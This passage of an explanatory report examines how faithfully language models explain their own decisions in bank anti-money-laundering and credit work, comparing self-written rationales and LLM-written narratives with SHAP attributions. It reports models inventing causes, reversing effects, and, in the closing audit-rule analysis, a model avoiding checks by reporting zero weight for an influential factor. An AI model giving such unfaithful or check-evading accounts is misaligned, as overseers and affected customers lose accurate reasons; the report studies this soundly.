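The self-explanations also differ from an agent's note on an alert because the models labelled each feature without seeing a case or their own prediction. The test therefore measured whether a model can forecast its general tendencies from a feature's name. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the names shaped the answers. They suggest replacing the names with neutral codes in the prompt, which would also guard against the kind of label effect that Karvonen and colleagues found with "max" and "min".

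The SHAP labels also have weaknesses. If a model's scores peak at deposits just under a reporting threshold, the correlation between deposit size and its share could be close to zero, and the test would label a decisive feature neutral. AlMarri and colleagues also acknowledge that the shares may vary with the background cases and the estimator's settings.

AlMarri and colleagues limited the number of model calls by using a version of SHAP that samples random orders of the features. With 21 features, five background cases and four random orders, each explained case took about 440 model calls, and the whole study took about 1.32 million. An agent as fast as Starling's, which needs up to 17 seconds per alert, would take up to about two hours to make 440 runs in sequence. A real alert file would have far more than 21 items to vary, so it would need more runs. AlMarri and colleagues say such models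 should not be used for certain tasks, including anti-money-laundering work, unless the user has first dealt with these problems.

### The loan data again, beside LightGBM

An overlapping group of researchers had already looked at the loan data more closely in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, October 2025). They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. They trained LightGBM on 80 percent of the loans and gave three language models the same 21 features without training them. The table shows each model's accuracy and the average size of its SHAP shares for four features.

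| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

Averaging LightGBM's predictions with Gemma's gave 0.70, which was worse than LightGBM alone. The models relied on many of the same features but ranked them differently. Some of this difference may not matter, because LendingClub's sub-grade (A1 to G5) is a finer version of its grade (A to G), and a model can get much the same information from either. The difference in loan length is harder to dismiss, because the language models hardly used it and it was valuable to LightGBM.

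A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's estimate that the borrower would repay but lowered the estimates of all three language models. Most people would expect the language models' result, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. LightGBM's result may reflect what the rate adds to the information already in the sub-grade. If so, a rationale that cited a high rate as a warning sign would be plausible, and it would be faithful to the language models but not to LightGBM.

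The evidence that self-explanations often fail to match SHAP is more limited than the paper's abstract implies. The published comparison covers only the direction of effect of two features, the sub-grade and the borrower's debt-to-income ratio. Across three models, five of the six comparisons broadly matched. The exception was Gemma, whose explanation was that more debt made repayment less likely, while its SHAP values at high debt levels indicated the opposite. The researchers did not ask the models to rank the features, so the study cannot show whether a model can identify which feature mattered most.

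### Taking words out of film reviews

An alert agent reads mostly prose, which has no columns to vary. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) treated each word as a feature. They asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, state its confidence, and score each word's importance from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in confidence.

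Among ChatGPT's own word scores, LIME and occlusion, no method was clearly more faithful than the others. One test deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. When ChatGPT gave its verdict before its word scores, the average drop was 0.27 for its own scores, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for occlusion. But the three methods differed greatly in which words they ranked as important.

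Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may not have been sensitive enough to tell good explanations from bad ones, because ChatGPT's confidence hardly changed when words were removed. Its confidence was 0.90 for a sentence that began "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies", and still 0.80 for the fragment "One of the , movies .", which had lost nearly all the meaningful words. When ChatGPT scored the words before giving its verdict, deleting a single word made no difference for 82.6 percent of words. The model may have filled the gap from context or treated it as a typing error. Either way, a word that mattered in the full sentence could look unimportant.

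ChatGPT's own scores were suspiciously uniform. Sentences averaged 18 words, but when it scored the words before answering, it used fewer than three distinct values per sentence, typically round ones such as 0.5. After seeing examples with more finely graded scores, it tended to copy the score an example gave the same word. The self-explanations took much less computation than LIME, though, because ChatGPT produced them along with its answer. LIME took about 20 minutes per sentence, even after the researchers reduced the number of altered copies from the default 5,000 to an average of 183.

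Asking ChatGPT for word scores also lowered its accuracy from 92 percent to 88 percent when the scores came after the verdict, and to 85 percent when they came before it. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each version of the prompt as a different model. A bank would likewise have to compute SHAP values with the exact instructions its agent uses in live work.

### Training a model to agree with itself

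A free-text rationale is hard to compare with an attribution because one is a paragraph and the other is a list of numbers. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) therefore compute two attributions. The first measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to the model's answer, and the second measures how much each word contributed to the explanation it then wrote. They define self-consistency as the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

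The researchers used this method to assemble more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models answering multiple-choice questions. Computing full Shapley values would have taken more than four minutes per example, so they used LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients, which tracks the model's internal sensitivity to each word. On one set of common-sense questions, the larger model's explanations had an average correlation of 0.18 by LIME and 0.42 by Layer Integrated Gradients. When the model wrote five explanations for the same answer, the best averaged 0.32 by LIME and the worst 0.05. Self-consistency was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

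They then trained the models to prefer the most consistent of the five explanations to the least consistent. For the larger model on the common-sense questions, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the correlation for the worst explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. The paper reports these gains as 13 and 57 percent, which makes them sound bigger than they are. The number of questions the models answered correctly changed very little. The gains carried over to other sets of questions, but a model trained on one attribution method's rankings improved little or not at all when measured by the other method.

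If the training had made the explanations more faithful in general, any reasonable attribution method should have shown some improvement. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. Their figures support a stronger conclusion, that LIME and the gradient method agreed no more often than chance, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. When each method picked the best of five explanations, the two chose the same one about 20 percent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent, which is what random picking would give.

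They reply that the models did not simply exploit quirks of one method, because a second similarity measure, not used in training, also improved. But that measure compares the same two attributions from the same method, so its improvement doesn't rule out that the models exploited a quirk of that method. The training has so far improved agreement, but nobody has shown that it improves faithfulness.

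Self-consistency also doesn't measure whether an explanation names the inputs that influenced it, which a bank would care about. Suppose the premium-service tag inclined the agent both to close the café's alert and to write a reassuring note about summer trade. The tag would rank high in both attributions, so the note would score well without mentioning the tag.

Human readers would not notice the difference. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of a sample of explanations on a scale of 1 to 3, and gave the untrained models 2.92 and the trained ones 2.88. For the smaller Llama model, nearly all of the gain on the common-sense questions depended on letting the trained version make the decisions as well as explain them. A bank that trained its agent this way would therefore slightly change the model that makes its decisions, and would need to test its dispositions again.

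### What a mismatch tells a bank

Suppose a bank computed Shapley values for the café's closure, and the premium tag had the largest share while the note named only the invoice. It would be tempting to treat SHAP as the answer key and mark the note wrong. Several things could produce the same mismatch:

- The note is unfaithful, and the tag did move the decision.
- The attribution is off. The agent may have reacted to a gap in the altered file, or its answers may have varied between calls.
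- Both are wrong, and the agent relied on something that neither covers, such as a phrase in its instructions.
- Both are right about different things. The note might report what settled this case, while the attribution describes how the case differs from the background.

The second possibility is more serious for a language model than for boosted trees. When SHAP changes the café's deposit total but not the number and average size of the deposits, the figures no longer add up. A tree model still follows its splits, but a language model may treat the discrepancy as suspicious. SHAP would then assign the deposit total a share for a contradiction that SHAP itself had created.

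Agreement between a rationale and an attribution is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two can match when the model behaves as general knowledge would predict, or when someone has trained it until they match. Agreement is stronger evidence when the reason is unexpected. If the note cited the premium tag as a reason and the attribution also ranked the tag first, general knowledge could hardly explain the match.

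### When the agent chooses what to read

All of these studies start from a fixed list of features or words. The café's agent started from an alert and decided what to fetch. It looked for an invoice because it saw foreign wires. If SHAP removed the wires from the alert, the agent would probably never request the invoice, so the invoice would be an input in some runs but not others, and no single list of features would cover all the runs.

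One response is to list only what the alert contained, but this can produce odd reasons. Suppose the wires lead the agent to an invoice for a large summer order, which also makes the cash look normal, and the agent closes the alert in 75 percent of runs. Without the wires, it never sees the invoice, treats the cash as suspicious and closes the alert in only 60 percent of runs. The wires would then get a positive share for closing the alert, although analysts would not find payments to unknown foreign companies reassuring.

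*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) instead treats the agent's tools as the players. The software runs the agent with different sets of tools, compares the responses, and estimates a Shapley value for each tool from a sample of the possible sets. On a public set of tool-using tasks, the scores were consistent between runs and separated relevant tools from irrelevant ones. For the café, this could show that access to the customer file mattered, but not whether the agent had used the opening date, the owner's name or the premium tag, since all three arrive through the same tool.

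Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that SHAP can be informative for a single step of an agent's work if the explanation also records which actions the agent could have taken and what it knew. Someone then has to combine the steps into an account of the whole run. Their experiment used 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. A language model marked each run for faults, such as losing track of the state of a booking, and they applied SHAP to a simple model that predicted success from those marks. SHAP identified which faults were associated with failure across all the runs, but not where any one run went wrong. This is a limited test of SHAP because it was used to explain the simple model, not the agent.

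*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a common format that breaks an agent's record into instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and memory, so that researchers can trace an action to any of them. A bank could similarly freeze everything the agent fetched for the café and vary only those items before the final decision. The list would then be fixed and could include the premium tag. But the attribution would miss any earlier influence of the tag, for example if the agent saw it and decided not to look up the owner's other companies.

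## Does it help to have a language model write up SHAP values?

Running SHAP on a language model can take hundreds of calls for each case. A cheaper way to combine the two is to run SHAP on the bank's ordinary scoring model and use a language model only to put the result into words. Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are experimenting with this for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. It takes three steps:

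1. The scoring model gives the alert a score, such as 0.70 for the café.
2. SHAP turns the score into a table of shares, one for each feature.
3. Software puts the largest shares into a prompt, usually with each feature's value, a typical value for comparison and a short description. A language model turns them into a paragraph, which researchers call a narrative.

A narrative may look like the agent's closure note, but a bank can check the narrative against the table it should match, and it has no such table for the note.

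### Two narratives for the café

From the café's shares of 0.292 for cash, 0.242 for foreign wires and 0.067 for the new owner, a language model might write this faithful narrative:

> The model scored this alert 0.70, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary café. High cash deposits added the most to the score (0.29), followed by transfers to new foreign counterparties (0.24). The recent change of owner added a little (0.07).

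A flawed one might read:

> The model scored this alert 0.70, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary café. Transfers to new foreign counterparties were the main reason, followed by high cash deposits, which the café split up to avoid reporting thresholds. The recent change of owner slightly lowered the score.

The second narrative wrongly puts the wires ahead of the cash and describes the new owner as lowering the score instead of raising it. It also adds a cause that no number supports. The model's cash feature is the month's total, which doesn't show the size of any single deposit or why the café made it. This third error is the most serious for the café, because the narrative accuses the owner of structuring.

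### Readers find them convincing

A reader without the table could not tell which of the two narratives to believe. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write up SHAP values for predictions about football matches, school results and loans. The 66 members of the public who took part saw the features but not the SHAP values, and found the narratives convincing in 93.2 percent of cases. Among 36 data scientists who also saw the SHAP values, the figure was 77.8 percent. The two groups also differed in training, so seeing the SHAP values may not be the only reason for the gap. Five of the data scientists objected that the narratives made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

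One of the paper's sample narratives wrongly describes a loan applicant as living in "their own house", although the data list the applicant as renting.

Narratives did help people understand the SHAP results. In a separate test, 68 people answered questions about loan decisions, using a narrative for some and a SHAP plot for others. They picked the best one-sentence summary of the decision 83.8 percent of the time with a narrative and 33.8 percent with a plot. When asked how a change in two features would affect the decision, they scored 64.7 percent with a narrative and 48.5 percent with a plot. They took about 10 percent longer to answer with a narrative.

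### Checking the prose against the table

Readers can't be relied on to find errors, so researchers have tried to automate the check. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had a second language model read each narrative and list every feature's rank, sign and any value the text gave. Ordinary code then compared the list with the SHAP table. The café's flawed narrative would score two out of three on signs and one out of three on ranks, because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place.

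In tests, the check flagged all 60 narratives generated from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives written by people. Four language models gave the right sign for 96 to nearly 100 percent of features in their narratives, and the right rank for 82 to 98 percent. The human writers, who were members of the research team, got about 97 percent of signs right, so they were no better than the models on this measure.

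The researchers then reversed every sign in the tables before the models saw them. A model that followed its table would have matched the original signs only through its usual errors, about 4 percent of the time. The models matched them 15 to 31 percent of the time. They seem to have replaced effects that sounded wrong, such as goals reducing a football team's chance of an award, with ones that sounded right.

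The claim about reporting thresholds would pass this check because it has no rank, sign or value to compare. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions, and they ask for them by prompting the model to suggest why each feature mattered. They tried to detect bad assumptions by measuring how low a probability a language model assigned to each sentence. This worked for most sentences they had deliberately made unreasonable, but not reliably for sentences from the narratives written from reversed tables.

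Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, used a language model to judge the narratives. It agreed with human labels on accuracy for 48 of 50 test narratives and caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. They suggest showing the user the ordinary chart whenever the judge scores a narrative too low. When they added five hand-written examples to teach the model writing the narratives a house style, the average accuracy score fell from 4.0 to 3.1 out of 4. Some of that fall may come from the judge, which gave one set of narratives zero for accuracy, possibly because it couldn't verify words like "larger". It also marked down a correct statement about a poisonous mushroom. Zytek and colleagues conclude that, without a highly accurate judge, it may be hard to trust narratives in high-risk domains.

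### Error rates in 2026

Those results are from December 2024. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on 100 cases from each of four datasets, covering credit, employment and education. Every case had an unfavourable outcome, such as a refused loan, and each narrative had to explain the three features with the largest shares. The table gives the percentage that each model got right.

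| Model | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

If the errors were independent, about one in 24 Claude narratives and nearly two in three GPT-4o mini narratives would contain at least one wrong sign. The more expensive models were more faithful, so a bank that picks a small model to save money should expect many more errors.

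In 86 percent of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. In a third of the school cases, all three features pointed towards passing, and the narratives from two of the models explained the prediction of failure with made-up problems. They cited past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class.

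A small language model could easily make the same error with a bank's alerts. In SAS's example, being a cash-intensive business lowered the café-like customer's risk, but a model asked to explain a high score could present that as a warning sign.

In the employment data, GPT-4o mini gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. This was because it often reversed the effect of having one to five years' work experience, which was more common among the women.

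Narrators also cited information that the scoring model had not used. When the prompt included a student's poor health, GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 28 percent of narratives, and nearly half of those mentions claimed that it affected the outcome, although the prompt said it had not. If a bank gave the narrator the café's whole customer file, the narrative could therefore cite the premium-service tag or the owner's birthplace as a reason for the score. Leaving the protected attributes out of the prompt removed almost all of these mentions but did not fix the sign errors.

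A bank could also have the narrator correct its own mistakes. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives, each about four features, and about 30 of the narratives contained an error. They had picked the worst of four batches, so that rate is higher than a bank should expect. A checker listed the errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the text, which cut the number of faulty narratives to six after one revision and three after two. The same checker did the final count, so the count leaves out any errors it missed.

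When He and Martens added a second reviewer to make the text flow better, 28 narratives were still faulty at the end. To make the text more coherent, this reviewer sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing an effect to fit common sense.

### A bank's money-mule pipeline

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, has used narratives on live alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud.

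The labelled data contained 2,176 records, 77 percent of them mules, identified through police seizure orders or the bank's own investigations. Because mules are much rarer among real customers, the team added unlabelled customers as presumed non-mules until there were five non-mules for every mule. They trained LightGBM on 280 features, most of them summarising transactions over the past 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. Among reviewed cases from four weeks in December 2025, 91 percent of the customers who scored above the alert threshold of 0.8 were mules, and the model found 82 percent of the mules.

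TreeSHAP calculates each feature's share of the score, and the ten largest go into the prompt. A language model on the bank's own hardware lists red flags, giving a reason and the supporting features for each. The prompt forbids speculation and the use of any other feature. Across 400 scored customers, the 15 most important features made up only about 46 percent of the total size of all shares. Ten features may therefore leave out much of what produced a score, although the top ten for an individual alert could cover more.

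The team compared three open-weight language models on 20 alerts. Evaluators, whom the paper describes only as blinded and independent, rated the narratives from 1 to 5.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known mule patterns | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable in a write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
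| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B. Across all three models, the most common errors were inflating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so a narrative that exaggerated the suspicion would still have reached the right conclusion. The test doesn't show what the models write about innocent customers, for whom an invented reason would do the most harm.

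Over a month of live use, analysts confirmed 89 percent of the system's alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the old rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures are weak evidence about the narratives' effect, because the bank replaced the detector at the same time and did not compare analysts with and without narratives. Analysts reported that narratives took less effort to read than SHAP charts. If the narratives also made analysts more willing to confirm alerts, they would have raised the confirmation rate even if the system caught no more mules. The bank retrains the detector on confirmed cases, so this would also affect later scores.

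The two published narratives also go beyond what SHAP can support. One suggests that a customer might be using established accounts for illicit purposes, which is a guess about motive. This rests partly on the "entity" having existed for over 32 years, which may be a misreading of the customer's age. Age is the model's most influential feature overall. Both narratives describe features as suspicious in combination, but the table gives only one share per feature, so it cannot show what a combination added.

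Zhang and colleagues seem to make a sign error in the text of their paper. They write that low activity shifts SHAP values negative and conclude that inactive accounts are a stronger signal of mules. But they describe negative values on the chart as meaning lower risk, so the conclusion should be the opposite.

### What the narrative inherits from the table

The argument for the hybrid is that SHAP does the arithmetic and the language model makes it readable. The evidence partly supports this. A good model with an automated check can write narratives that almost always match their tables, and non-specialists understand these narratives better than charts. But a fixed template could have produced the faithful café narrative with no risk of a wrong sign. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish such restatements from narratives, which link the features to the outcome through cause and effect.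 The language model mainly contributes these causal links, which no table can confirm.

A narrative that matches its table has all the table's limits, including its dependence on the background data. Prose can also make a SHAP value easier to misread. "High cash deposits added 0.29" sounds as if the score would fall by 0.29 without them, when it would fall by 0.40.

A SHAP value that looks wrong may mean that the underlying model has learned something odd, which the bank would want to know. Language models tend to hide these cases when they write up the values. For example, a LightGBM model treated a higher interest rate as a sign that a borrower would repay, and a language model might well report the opposite effect because the real one conflicts with common sense.

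Even a perfect narrative would explain only the café's score, not the closure. If the bank showed the narrative to the agent, it could also influence the disposition. A false claim in it about reporting thresholds could lead the agent to escalate, and the agent's note might repeat the claim as a finding.

A bank that keeps the SHAP table with the narrative can still check the narrative against it years later. Without the table, an examiner could not verify the reasons in the narrative, just as they could not verify those in the agent's note.

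## How far can the producer of an explanation shape it?

A bank that keeps the SHAP table with every narrative still chooses how to compute the table. Its choices can change which reasons come first, and it could defend several of the resulting explanations. Picking the one that sounds best is manipulation in a broad sense, even if every statement in it is true and nobody intends to manipulate. For example, a compliance team that tries three chart formats and keeps the one that draws the fewest questions has selected for reassuring explanations, even if it only wanted to save time.

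### Many defensible charts for one alert

Suppose the bank should have repeated its customer checks when the café changed owner, but did not. Showing the new owner as a reason for the alert would then be awkward for the bank. The new owner added 0.067 to the score, the least of the three reasons, so a bank that displays only the top two leaves it out. The bank can easily defend that limit because cash and wires account for 89 percent of the total, and it may even have set the limit years earlier to save space on the screen.

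The number of reasons is one of at least five choices open to whoever produces the chart:

| Choice | Two options for the café | Effect on the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Background data | Ordinary cafés or cash-heavy cafés | Cash comes first or gets no share |
| Grouping | Wires and new owner listed separately or added together | Cash comes first or second |
| Binning | Exact cash total or a range | The share for cash can shrink |
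| Method | SHAP or LIME | The order is the same here, but the two often disagree on real models |
| Reasons shown | Three or two | The new owner appears or disappears |

With two options for each choice, the bank could produce up to 32 charts for this one alert. An examiner would struggle to say which is right. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

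### What binning does to a share

Binning replaces an exact value with a range, such as "aged 30 to 39". Data teams do it for ordinary reasons, for example to make a table easier to read, and the people who look at the chart may never know it was done.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used US census data from Virginia to measure how SHAP explanations change with the way features are represented. Their XGBoost models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 or had public health insurance. For one person, SHAP ranked age first among the reasons when it received exact ages and fifth when it received ages grouped into 12 ranges, although the model had not changed.

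When the income model was also retrained on binned ages, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. The 20-place move is less dramatic than it sounds, because the income data has only eight features. A move that large is possible only because the encoding gave every category, such as each occupation, its own column and rank.

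The importance of race was just as sensitive. On the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought it close to zero. At least 98 percent of the explanations still added up to the outcome the model predicted, so checking the totals would have flagged almost none of them.

Hwang and colleagues then kept the model fixed and used software to search for the age ranges that moved age furthest down the list. This manipulation was easier to detect, because about 3 to 11 percent of the explanations added up to the wrong outcome, depending on the dataset and the number of ranges.

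The café example shows how the trace arises. Suppose the bank's explanation software puts every business with less than $50,000 of monthly cash into one range and gives them all the same typical value. The software then treats the café's $30,000 the same as an ordinary café's $5,000, so cash gets a share of zero. The wires get 0.15 and the new owner gets 0.05. With the base value of 0.10, these shares add up to 0.30, but the alert's recorded score is 0.70, so anyone who compared the two numbers would see that something was wrong.

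Narrower ranges leave a much smaller gap. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* used a fixed random forest and 120 people from an older US census dataset, and tried six ways of dividing their ages into ranges. The predicted class changed for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of the people. For 45 to 94 percent, the class stayed the same but the SHAP share for age changed, and the change was larger than 95 percent of those produced by rerunning SHAP. The paper also proves that this kind of binning gives exactly the SHAP values that the unchanged model would give for a rounded person compared with rounded background data. A bank that binned a café's data this way would get a correct explanation for a slightly altered version of the café.

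The top three features typically stayed the same in that experiment, so an analyst who saw only three reason codes would probably not notice a difference. The risk is greater for anyone who relies on the size of a feature's share, for instance to argue that a customer's age hardly mattered. Both studies used census data, so the effect on a bank's alerts could be larger or smaller.

None of these choices changes the scoring model, but *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* also cites research showing that a developer can build a biased model for which SHAP and LIME produce harmless-looking explanations.

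### The choices behind a note

The producer of a rationale has more freedom, because no formula limits what the text can contain. A bank starts with a house template. If the headings cover only transactions, documents and account history, the agent has no obvious place to mention the café's premium-service tag. A template can also call for evidence that might otherwise be left out. The one that Torres and colleagues used for money-laundering alerts made the model list contradicting or missing evidence separately from the evidence that supported its recommendation.

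A producer can also shape an explanation through instructions on tone and content. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had GPT-4o write explanations from SHAP values and changed their tone by adding an instruction to the prompt. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) varied the requested length from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". A bank might tell its agent to be brief, to sound confident and to leave out commercially sensitive details. Each instruction is reasonable, but the last would remove the premium tag from every note.

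The bank also decides when the agent writes the note. It could ask for one on the day the alert is closed, or only when an examiner requests the file. By then the account may have a year of uneventful history, and if the model can see that history, the closure will be easier to justify.

Regeneration gives the producer the most control. Suppose the agent closes 1,000 alerts on customers like the café and cites the premium tag in 250 of its first drafts. A reviewer thinks a customer's commercial status has no place in these notes and sends back every draft that mentions it. If one new draft in four also mentions it, the agent will write about 1,333 drafts in all, and about 333 will cite the tag. None of the 1,000 notes on file will cite it, although the rejected drafts were the most informative.

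An analyst can get the same result by deleting a sentence from a finished note. If the file still presents the text as the agent's reasoning, a later reader can't tell who left the tag out. Customers can also influence the text through material they supply, such as invoices and payment references. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that text merely present in the context shifted the decisions of all eight models it tested.

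### The same decision with different reasons

Regenerating an explanation would be harmless if a model gave the same reasons every time. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this with language models that checked whether documents written for human-resources departments followed their instructions. Each model repeated the check several times, giving a yes-or-no verdict and a justification each time. The verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time.

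The justifications were much less stable. Shergadwala measured the share of runs that gave the most common justification for a question. It was above 90 percent when the model only had to find a specific item in the text, between 35 and 83 percent for matters of judgment such as tone, and as low as 19 percent for questions that involved counting. The measure is strict because it treats "155 words" and "156 words" as different justifications. In a bank's case file, though, giving two different cash totals as the reason for the same closure would be a serious matter.

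A fixed list of permitted reasons makes the answers more consistent. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked a model for three ranked reasons in a financial-adviser task, then asked again about the same client. The reason at a given rank changed 93 percent of the time when the model used its own words and 24 percent of the time when it had to choose from 18 named client fields. Much of that drop comes from no longer counting a paraphrase as a change. A list also restricts what the agent can cite, so it can't mention the premium tag if the list omits it.

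The evidence on wording is more mixed:

- Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, told three models to answer as people of different ages, religions and politics. The models classified social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal and listed the words that decided it. For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement between the personas was 0.81 to 0.86 on the classification and 0.71 to 0.76 on the words, where 1 is perfect. The reasons moved somewhat more than the decisions, but Yang and colleagues conclude that the models resisted strong steering.
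- Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt on Qwen3-32B. The normalised gain was between 26.3 and 29.9 percent, with no significant difference.
- *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models whether restoring a missing part of the input would change their answer. With the question reworded, they still underestimated the change in 52 of 64 comparisons.

These results suggest that small changes in phrasing matter less than a suspicious examiner might fear. But Mayne and colleagues' prompts all asked for the same thing in different words. The results therefore don't rule out problems with the instructions that would worry an examiner most, such as an instruction to omit commercial details, which changes what the note is allowed to contain.

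The requested length of a note can also affect the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models choices between risky options. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models choose more like a perfectly rational decision-maker, but asking for a longer one often undid some of that. The choices of more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, were stable. A bank that changes the length of its notes should therefore retest its dispositions.

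### What an outsider can recompute

Once the settings are fixed, an attribution has one correct result. Anyone with the model, the data, the settings and, for sampling methods, the random seed can recompute it and compare it with the bank's chart. If the numbers differ, either the chart or the record of how the bank made it is wrong.

Recomputing an explanation can still miss a selective choice. Hwang and colleagues describe an auditor who has access to the model and to data that the company has already prepared. The auditor can run SHAP on any person in the dataset, but the results will contain the same distortion because the data were binned beforehand. An outsider needs the raw records and the code that turned them into features. The outsider can then also change the settings, for example by using a second set of background data to see whether cash still comes first. Such changes show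 how much the reasons depend on the bank's choices, whereas reproducing the bank's chart shows only that the bank did what it claimed.

A rationale cannot be checked in the same way. It is text sampled from a model, and that model may no longer be available when an examiner asks about the rationale. *Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering* (2025) says that researchers cannot guarantee full reproducibility without access to the exact state of the model at the time. The study addressed this by fixing the random seeds and archiving the intermediate outputs. Even an unchanged model can give different results on the same input. Shergadwala cites a study in which accuracy differed by up to 15 percent between identical runs, even with the models set to be as deterministic as possible.

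If the bank asks the agent again why it closed the café's alert, it gets a new text. How similar the two texts are doesn't show whether the first was right. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, as OCBC does, could in principle save everything needed to reproduce a note word for word. That would prove that the agent wrote the note, but not that the invoice was the reason for the closure, because there is no formula to check a rationale against.

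### Safeguards against selective explanation

The safeguards have to limit the producer's choices before the awkward cases arrive, and leave a record when someone departs from them.

| Safeguard | For an attribution | For a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and record before use | Background data, groups and bins, method and software version, number of reasons shown | Model version, instructions, template, sampling settings, time of writing |
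| Have someone independent check | Recompute from raw records, then repeat with other background data | Compare the facts with the records, and repeat a sample of cases to see how much the reasons vary |
| Keep | The full table, including shares the analyst didn't see | Every draft, the reason for each rejection, and every edit with its author |

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* sets a good example for the first row. It recorded its settings, measures and random seeds in a configuration file before the final results came in. Its software also computed a hash of the model, a short code that changes if any part of a tree changes, and checked it again after producing the explanations. A bank could do the same for its scoring model with little effort. When it needs to change a setting, it can rerun a sample of old alerts under both the old and new settings and record which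 reasons changed.

Where supervisors allow a model that is hard to explain, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest frequent repeatability tests, some of them by third parties. The bank would have to give the testers its settings as well as its model.

Keeping every draft matters most for rationales. Some rejections are right, because a draft that gets the cash total wrong should not go on file. An outsider needs to know whether a rejection corrected a fact or removed a reason. Anyone with the drafts could count the 333 that cited the premium tag. A log like the one FIS describes would need to include unused drafts.

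The bank also has to decide which notes to check. Following up the awkward reasons that agents cite seems sensible, but it teaches the producer that citing them causes trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, worked out this problem mathematically. In their set-up, a model answers a question and then reports a weight between 0 and 1 for each factor that influenced it. A checker changes some of the factors, one at a time, and measures how often the answer changes. The penalty for a factor is the squared gap between the reported weight and the measured rate. Its average value is:

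$$(p - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

Here *p* is the reported weight, Δ is the true rate at which the answer changes, and *n* is the number of re-runs. The second term is the effect of chance, which is present even when the report is honest.

Suppose changing the premium tag would reverse the café's disposition half the time, and the checker makes three re-runs. An honest weight of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.083, and a weight of 0 has an average penalty of 0.333. The honest weight therefore has the lower penalty if the checker tests the tag whatever weight the model reports. But if the checker tests only the factors that the model reports as important, a weight of 0 avoids both the check and the penalty.

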